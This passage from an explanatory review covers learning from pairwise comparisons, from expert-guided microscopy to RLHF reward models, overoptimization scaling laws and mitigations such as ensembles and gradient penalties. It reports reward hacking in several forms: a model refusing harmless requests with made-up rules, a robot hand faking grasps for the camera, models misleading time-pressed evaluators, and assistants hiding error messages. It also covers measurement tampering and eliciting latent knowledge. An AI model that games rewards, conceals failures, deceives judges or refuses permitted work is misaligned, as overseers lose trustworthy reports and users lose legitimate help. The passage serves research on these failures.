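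BOARS also ran on a working microscope, whereas the 2026 study used simulated images and stored loops. BOARS made 110 measurements in under 30 minutes; measuring every point in the image would have taken 15 to 24 hours. At that pace, an expert casting three votes per measurement would have about five seconds for each vote, which is a better argument for an AI voter than the 75% figure. Biswas and colleagues leave connecting their new method to a live microscope for future work.

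### A new spectrum behind a familiar image

The BOARS results also point to a weakness in the AI voter. The surface image of the film had little correlation with the symmetry of the loops, particularly in the second sample. The team attributes this to defects below the surface, which affect the symmetry more than the surface does but don't show in the image. Two places can therefore look alike in the image but give different loops.

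In the 2026 algorithm, the AI voter matches each new location to an earlier one. For films, the program represents each location by its image patch, although the paper's diagram describes matching spectra instead. If the match depends on the image, the AI voter ignores the loop recorded at the new location, so a remarkable loop from an ordinary-looking place gets the utility of an ordinary loop from a similar patch. The risk is probably smaller for loop area than for symmetry, because area depends strongly on domain type, which is visible in the image. Comparing spectra would help, although the similarity index can be misleading there too.

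The AI voter has a further limitation, whichever kind of data it compares. It assigns a new sample the utility of the closest match among earlier samples, and none of those has a higher utility than the current best. It can therefore never predict that a new sample is more likely than not to beat the current best. At most it can predict a tie, when the current best is itself the closest match, so reliably recognizing an improvement requires the expert. Biswas and colleagues show one simulated image that the AI voter preferred to the current best, but under the rule they describe, that preference could only have come from a tie or from drawing the vote at random.

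The pattern of corrections fits this. In one run on the second set of loops, the expert's corrections rose sharply several times, which the researchers attribute mostly to the discovery of better spectra. Votes on new discoveries matter most to the search, so an average accuracy of 75–84% may overstate how useful the AI voter is. Always voting for the current best over the new sample would also be right most of the time, since most new samples are not improvements. Reporting the correction rate separately for comparisons with the current best would make the AI voter's contribution clearer.

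The program could reduce the delay by calling the expert as soon as it records a spectrum unlike all the earlier ones, instead of waiting for the next scheduled check. This would combine voting with the novelty scores described earlier, and the expert would decide whether the unfamiliar spectrum was interesting or merely noisy.

### Learning the utility without an AI voter

In May 2026, an overlapping team published a different way to use pairwise votes, called *deep-kernel pairwise learning*, in *Beyond Scalar Objectives* (Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Scripps AI Enablement's summary, *DKPL*, describes it as a form of deep kernel learning in which the Gaussian process learns utilities directly from the votes. In each round, the program selects two new places, favouring those with high predicted utility or high uncertainty. The expert compares the two results with each other and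 with the current best.

The earlier method first fits the utilities, then passes them to a second model as if the microscope had measured them. A sample compared three times may then look as well understood as one compared thirty times. Learning directly from the votes lets the uncertainty from sparse or contradictory votes carry through to the predictions, and so to the choice of the next measurement.

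Experts can also declare two results equally good, or mark a preference as weak, moderate or strong, so that a hesitant vote has less influence. This would help with the three loops in the earlier example. If the expert calls A and B equal, calls B and C equal, and prefers A to C, the votes no longer form a cycle. Evenly spaced utilities can then explain them, provided the model treats small gaps as ties. An expert who cannot compare two results still has to record a tie or a weak preference, which is not quite the same thing.

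Another way to get more information from each question is to ask the expert for the best option in a whole range, instead of a vote between two. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* gives the example of scientists turning a molecule on a screen until they find the best orientation. This method suits problems where a computer can show every option immediately, but a microscope would have to measure the whole range before the expert could choose.

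The May study first tested its method on stored lead titanate data with a known ground truth. According to Bulanadi and colleagues, the method learned physically meaningful structures and concentrated on the most informative regions. This is a useful check that expert comparisons can guide a microscope to the right places. It can't show whether votes outperform metrics in the cases that motivate the method, because having a known ground truth means the right answer can be established without votes. The BOARS test and the simulated images have the same limitation.

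The team then applied the method to domain walls in two other materials. In bismuth ferrite, polarization can turn by different angles across a wall, and the method distinguished high-angle walls from low-angle ones. In erbium manganite, it found head-to-head walls, where the polarization on both sides points towards the wall, and tail-to-tail walls, where it points away. These two types carry opposite bound charges, which can affect how well they conduct electricity. Physicists already knew of both types, so the method did not uncover a new phenomenon, but the result is evidence that it can find distinctions experts care about.

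These distinctions are harder to reduce to a standard metric than loop area, but a metric is possible if the microscope measures the direction of polarization accurately enough. The angle at a wall is already a number. The charge at a wall depends on how much polarization points into it from each side, so a formula could give head-to-head walls a positive score and tail-to-tail walls a negative one. Searching for the highest score would then find only head-to-head walls, while searching for the highest absolute score would look for both types. Whoever writes the formula has to know beforehand that both types exist, or at least think to ignore the sign. An expert comparing images can recognize the second type when it appears and start voting for it.

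## Language models trained on a reward model learned from comparisons

Training a language model involves far more answers than people have time to compare, so developers have people compare a sample of them and use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores the rest. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a score

The standard method, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. This *initial model* writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is usually another language model, altered to output one number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable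 as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which the microscope studies also used. For each comparison, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))]

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.29 if the preferred answer scores 1.1 points higher and 1.39 if it scores 1.1 points lower.

Developers then optimize against the score in one of two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the software returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats over many rounds. Developers often add the KL penalty described earlier, with the initial language model as the reference.

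The best possible result of that penalized training has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

initial probability × e^(score / penalty strength)

Suppose the penalty strength is 0.5 and the reward model wrongly scores one of two equally good answers 2 points higher. Training then multiplies that answer's probability relative to the other's by e⁴, or about 55.

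A reward model is most likely to make large errors on answers unlike those that people compared. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), its scores for such answers can depend mostly on features that only accompanied quality in ordinary answers, such as an authoritative tone. Length is another such feature, and OpenAI researchers have seen models trained on a reward model write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

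### The founding experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of how far optimization against a reward model can go before it does harm. Using people as the gold measure would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

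The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The gain is relative to the initial model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the damage builds up. Both depend on the optimizer and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They think the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

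For example, in best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 4.

| d | KL divergence | Answers per prompt (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these values, any n between 6 and 22,000 keeps at least three-quarters of the best possible gain, and nobody is likely to generate 24 million answers to one prompt. The exact choice of n therefore matters fairly little in best-of-n sampling here, although raising n beyond 147 reduces the gain.

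With the same α and β, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at a much larger d of e³, or about 20. Reinforcement learning moves the language model much farther from where it started for the same gain, so both the improvement and the damage arrive at larger values of d, and the later peak doesn't mean that the method is safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods.

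The table converts n to KL divergence with the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. For n = 147, if no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.04. The conversion is sound for long answers but can be badly wrong for short ones. Plotting the gold score against n avoids the problem.

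Training against a flawed reward model can make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimizing its score does no harm. The rise followed by a fall still recurs, however. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions received its reward from lists of grading criteria. On a separate benchmark, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

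### A riddle and its gold score

One prompt in the 2022 experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, one of the small reward models picked "A sponge", which is correct. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34, a clear case of over-optimization.

The best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

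One riddle can't show how often this happens, and Gao and colleagues include it partly to show that results from single prompts are much noisier than averages. But the riddle does show that their curves measure agreement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which could score a wrong answer above a right one. They say the main limitation of the work is the gap between that model's labels and what people want.

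### More comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in that experiment did little better than chance. Beyond that, adding new comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. The researchers didn't find a simple formula for the effect of data.

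Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. The best of m such draws is at most about σ√(2 ln m) above average, so even someone who learned everything the comparisons could reveal would be limited by the number of answers compared. A limit K on the KL divergence imposes a similar ceiling. Together they give

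gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The paper also proves that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this bound.

In practice, K should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3. Raising it faster risks over-optimization, and raising it more slowly yields less improvement than is available.

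To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

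A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic formulas fit the smallest proxy about equally well. √(ln M) fits the larger proxies slightly better. With either formula, returns diminish quickly. √(ln M) grows by only 40% when the number of comparisons rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so datasets with more comparisons also covered more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons, and a laboratory that collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less benefit. The tests also reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model. The paper leaves training a new model, and human preferences, to future work.

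### Larger reward models

In the 2022 experiment, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed a higher peak. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimization, but the 6-billion-parameter model over-optimized about as much as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested larger evaluators in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and used these models as reward models. Larger judges delayed reward hacking and allowed a higher peak, but every run ended in severe reward hacking.

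The researchers then trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. This time the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. That was a success by the test Gao and colleagues introduced.

When the researchers inspected 100 answers from one of the most successful models, they found that every one refused a harmless request, cited made-up rules against it, and praised the refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy. On a public benchmark's creative-writing prompts, another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the model's answers to those of a standard competitor about 90% of the time.

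This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and a language model with only 8 billion parameters produced it. Checking the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge with written grading criteria scored 89.7 and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet optimizing against the judge with written criteria lowered the gold score, while optimizing against reasoning judges raised it.

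### Methods that skip the reward model

Some developers use *direct preference optimization* (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model. They train the language model directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a reference copy of the model. DPO still relies on a proxy. Its implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model and its probability under the reference copy, and training fits this reward to the same limited set of comparisons.

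Direct alignment methods seem to produce similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization with three of these methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested standard methods on summarizing Reddit posts and found that performance peaked after only 30–40% of the training data and then got worse. The gold measure of performance was another reward model.

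### KL penalties and early stopping

In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty gave no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping training early. The gold score at any given distance from the initial model was about the same with or without the penalty, and the penalty only made training settle sooner. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent reward hacking of their judges either.

Ackermann and colleagues got more encouraging results, including some with a gold measure that a language model can't exploit. They trained small models, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with known answers. In some runs the reward came from a program that checked the answer and its format, and in others from a small language model acting as judge. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models answered correctly.

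| Training method | Checking program, 0.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model learned to get high scores from the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, and it almost stopped solving problems. The penalty prevented this. But when the reward came from the checking program, the smaller model scored 8 percentage points lower with the same kind of penalty, because the penalty limited real improvements. A KL penalty is therefore most useful when the reward is least reliable, and developers may not know in advance how reliable it is.

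The gradient penalty in the last row is based on the idea that two nearly identical answers should be about equally good, so a reward that changes sharply between them is probably wrong. The method steers training away from places where small changes to the model cause large changes in reward, without keeping the model close to its initial version. It also beat the KL penalty with reward models learned from comparisons. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. In that test, though, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts. The researchers also warn that the method could steer training towards errors that are broad and smooth. A reward model that slightly overrates every confident answer might have such an error.

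According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), keeping a language model closer to its reference model while it trains on stored data can increase reward hacking when it later trains on its own answers.

Early stopping is simpler than any penalty, but the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so it requires a gold measure that is practical to use during training and that the language model hasn't learned to exploit. In the experiment with reasoning judges, anyone monitoring the gold score would have seen no reason to stop.

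### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the principle as assigning a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain. One way is to use the lowest score in the group as the reward. If three reward models score one answer 2, 5 and 8 and another 4, 4 and 4, the second gets the higher reward even though the first has the higher average.

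This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose J reward models each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) start from the standard formula for the variance of the average error:

variance = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With no correlation, five models reduce the variance to 20% of σ² and a hundred reduce it to 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 60%, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. High correlations are plausible because developers often train reward models on related data and start from similar language models. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work showing that ensembles do better when their members already differ before reward-model training begins.

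Disagreement between reward models can't reveal errors they all share. If five models each add a point for a confident tone, their average includes the full point. The paper proves that the scores alone can't expose such an error, because the scores would be the same if confident answers really were one point better. Finding it requires an outside measure of quality.

Noise in an outside measure looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share. The proposed remedy is to use two outside measures with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers and a judge kept out of the ensemble, rather than two closely related language models.

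### Fresh comparisons on new outputs

The remaining option is to keep the reward model up to date. Developers optimize for a while, collect comparisons of the new answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting a run of length d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up.

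With α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single run to d = 4 gains 4 × (1 − 0.25 ln 4), or about 2.6. Four rounds of length 1, each with a new reward model, gain 4. The estimate can't hold for very many short rounds, since the estimated gain would then grow without limit.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates human feedback. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but the gains also shrank. Starting each round from the original language model was the most robust choice, though it limited how far optimization could go. Runs that used other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Even when new comparisons correct the reward model, the language model may keep behavior it learned from the old one.

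Fresh comparisons also require people to keep judging answers throughout training, the expense that reward models were meant to avoid. Researchers usually avoid it in their experiments too. The tests of mitigations described here used another model, a simulation or a set of known answers as the gold measure, never a panel of people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system against human judgments kept out of training. Even a small sample can be useful. In the experiment with reasoning judges, two capable AI judges missed the fake refusals, and the researchers found them by reading the answers.

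## The simulated robot hand and what a human judge cannot see

Reading the answers exposed the fake refusals because the text contained all the information a reader needed. But someone watching a video of a robot may lack the information they need, however carefully they watch. OpenAI and DeepMind encountered this problem in 2017, in the experiments that first scaled learning from human comparisons up to modern neural networks.

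### Teaching a backflip by comparison

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Their system runs three processes at once:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
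2. Software picks pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person says which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these answers and supplies the reward for the first process.

The predictor gives each moment a reward, and a clip's score is the sum of those rewards. The scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, which is adjusted to allow for people answering at random 10% of the time.

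A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which researchers made in less than an hour. Over the same period, the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips, but it produced a less elegant flip.

The standard reward formulas for the researchers' robotics tasks penalize large torques, or twisting forces at the joints. Viewers can't see torque, so the researchers had already removed those penalties.

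Another failure came from the reward predictor. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the predictor had to estimate the reward in situations nobody had judged, and its estimates were too high. Collecting comparisons throughout training gives people a chance to correct such errors.

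### A hand in front of the object

OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was learning to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. More comparisons would not have fixed this. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth, and report that this solved the problem. They don't give figures for how often it happened before or after.

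Every point on a straight line through a camera's lens lands on the same spot in the picture, so a hand around a ball and a hand in front of it can look almost alike. The nearer hand looks slightly bigger (moving it from 100 centimetres away to 90 enlarges it by 11%), but a judge who has a few seconds and doesn't know the hand's exact size can't use that to tell the two apart.

The judges were right about what the clips showed. A reward predictor that matched their answers perfectly would still have rewarded the fake grasp, because the clips didn't show whether the hand held anything. The A-Lab's critics faced the same difficulty with crystal structures that share a diffraction pattern.

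The misrepresentation happens earlier here than in the spectroscopy examples. In those, the instrument recorded the second peak and the scalarizer discarded it, so an analyst could go back to the spectrum. The raw observation of the robot hand lacks the depth information, so keeping all of it doesn't help. New human judges don't help either if they watch the same clips.

### Two policies and a misled vote

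Suppose one policy grasps the ball in 60% of its attempts and looks successful in exactly those. A second policy grasps it in 10% of attempts but looks successful in 90%. A judge compares one clip from each and prefers whichever looks successful.

Only the second policy looks successful in 36% of pairs (0.9 × 0.4), and only the first does in 6% (0.6 × 0.1). The rest are ties, so the second policy wins 86% of the comparisons that produce a winner. A judge who could see whether the hand held the ball would prefer the first policy in 93% of such comparisons.

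More votes would only make the 86% estimate more precise. Training on these votes favours the second policy, so apparent success rises from 60% to 90% while real success falls from 60% to 10%.

### A judge who forms beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a general theory. Their judge sees an observation o and forms a belief about which events s produced it. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the judge values the observation at

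apparent value(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where B(s | o) is the probability that the judge gives to s after seeing o. The judge then votes according to the Bradley–Terry model, using apparent values. Real people are less consistent than this, so the researchers regard the assumption as optimistic.

They define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the judge overestimates the policy by more on average, and the policy looks better.
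- *Overjustification*: the judge underestimates the policy by less on average, but the policy is actually worse. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The main theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and observations that depend only on what happened. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two failures. The reason is short. For any policy, averaged over its attempts,

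apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the difference between apparent and true value (apparent minus true) is larger for the policy that looks best. Its value is therefore overestimated more or underestimated less than that of the truly best policy.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can switch off error messages, so an empty log may mean that it hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average with error messages on and 0 with them off.

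A judge who thinks an empty log is as likely to conceal a failure as not values it at −3. A visible failure is valued at −5, so hiding errors looks worth 1.5. Even a judge who is 80% sure that an empty log conceals a failure values it at −4.8, and so still rewards concealment. The incentive to hide errors disappears only when the judge is more than 83% sure.

Making the judge more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose only 10% of attempts can succeed, so the best choice is not to try. A judge who is 90% sure that empty logs hide failures values an empty log at −5.4, while an attempt that hides nothing averages −3.9. Training then favours an assistant that tries anyway to avoid looking dishonest, which is called overjustification.

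### When the judge's beliefs are known

If developers knew exactly what a judge believed had happened in each clip, they could treat her vote as a judgment of those events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand. If a judge approves of a clip because she thinks the hand is holding the ball, her vote is evidence that she values holding the ball. Training can then reward holding the ball instead of the pose in the clip.

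Votes may still leave the true reward ambiguous. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. Suppose the judge considers both cases equally likely and her votes imply an average value of 6. The separate values could be 6 and 6, or they could be 2 for a success with the messages left on and 10 for one with them switched off. Votes on the logs cannot rule out the second pair, which would make concealing errors the better policy.

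In general, two reward functions are indistinguishable if, under the judge's beliefs, their totals differ by the same constant for every observation. The ambiguity disappears when any two reward functions with this property would lead to the same behaviour. Lang and colleagues show that it disappears in another of their examples, and that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values.

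The researchers tried the correction on four small simulated problems where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour. It found the best behaviour in three. In one of these, the votes hadn't determined the reward, and they attributed the success to luck.

Outside a simulation, nobody can write down a judge's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré suggest describing beliefs by a smaller set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and using a large AI model to estimate them. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

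### People who had too little time

A judge can also miss information that is available but slow to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using paid evaluators and two 7-billion-parameter language models. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test.

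The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
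| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but afterward they invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent at least as long on these outputs as on outputs from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

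The study is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never received the passage. In about 86–88% of cases, the language model received too little of the passage to work out the answer. When they provided the full passages, used a newer language model and made some other changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

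They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So cutting the passages explains the lack of improvement better than it explains the original decline.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply in which the original authors say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what happens when the reward comes from a judge without the evidence, as with the robot hand, but it can't show how often developers who supply the evidence would get the same result.

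Other work reports a similar problem in language models. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language in a shopping-assistant test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that an answer that looks sourced can be distinguished from one that is sourced only if someone checks, a step that training on preferences usually leaves out.

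### AI judges of robot videos

Developers now often use AI models to judge robot videos, and robots exploit those judges too. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors partly to what the camera can't show and partly to unfamiliar scenes. The paper's own judge reasons about changes from frame to frame. Robots that learned from its scores alone succeeded at 24 of 40 new tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for the other judges tested.

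*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that two usual checks miss. In simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer of several, and a reward model called Robometer scored eight frames of each attempt. The researchers compared training on these scores with training on the simulator's own record of the drawers, then ran the trained policies on a real robot.

| Reward used in training | Simulation, right drawer | Simulation, wrong drawer | Real robot, right drawer | Real robot, wrong drawer |
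|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The success rate rose under Robometer, so a developer watching only that number would have been satisfied. Robometer also passed a test of accuracy, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Successes and wrong-drawer openings both scored well above the average attempt, so training made both more common.

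Unlike the grasp, this error was visible in the frames, but the judge didn't use them properly, so the researchers could fix it without adding a camera. They redrew each frame to put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. This assumes that software can identify those objects and redraw the scene as if they hadn't moved.

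### Better views, outside checks and AI assistants

OpenAI's white lines made depth easier to judge, and a second camera at the side would do the same. Either remedy works only if someone knows what is missing from the picture and the system can't fool the new view along with the old one. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies cases where a system manipulates several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. If three sensors fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts, but a single action that fools all three removes that protection.

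Independent checks, such as the simulator's record of the drawers, use information that the judge doesn't have. Checking every attempt can be impractical, but a sample may be enough. In the example with two policies, suppose an inspector sees the full scene in a random share q of attempts and marks fake grasps as failures. The faking policy's approval is then 0.1 + 0.8(1 − q), which falls below the honest policy's 60% once q exceeds 37.5%. If each exposed fake scores −9 instead of 0, the threshold drops to 3.75%. This works only if the inspector is reliable and the policy can't predict which attempts will be inspected.

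AI assistants can help a judge by criticizing an answer, writing tests, or arguing the opposing side in a debate. This help is more useful for the long passage than for the robot hand, because an assistant can search 5,000 tokens faster than a person can. An assistant that receives the same clip of the hand may not be able to evaluate it any better than the judge can. The method also assumes that the assistant's errors don't mislead people. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested most such methods without including subtle, misleading errors.

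### Reading what a model represents

The AI system may have information that the judge lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to extract that information. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, and the model may represent the tampering internally even though its predicted video looks fine.

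One approach is to train a second program, a *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond. A *direct translator* reports whether the predictor represents the diamond as present. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. If people supply correct training answers, both reporters agree in training. They disagree only when the video is misleading, such as when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Developers have no correct answers for those cases.

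The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published the problem, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a human simulator could use that state to choose at random among stories that fit the video. These counterexamples describe the worst case, often on the assumption that simulating a person is easier than translating, and real models might not behave this way.

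Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, recovered correct answers when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output was wrong or evasive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The methods that worked best overall started the model's reply for it and let it continue, without reading its internal activity.

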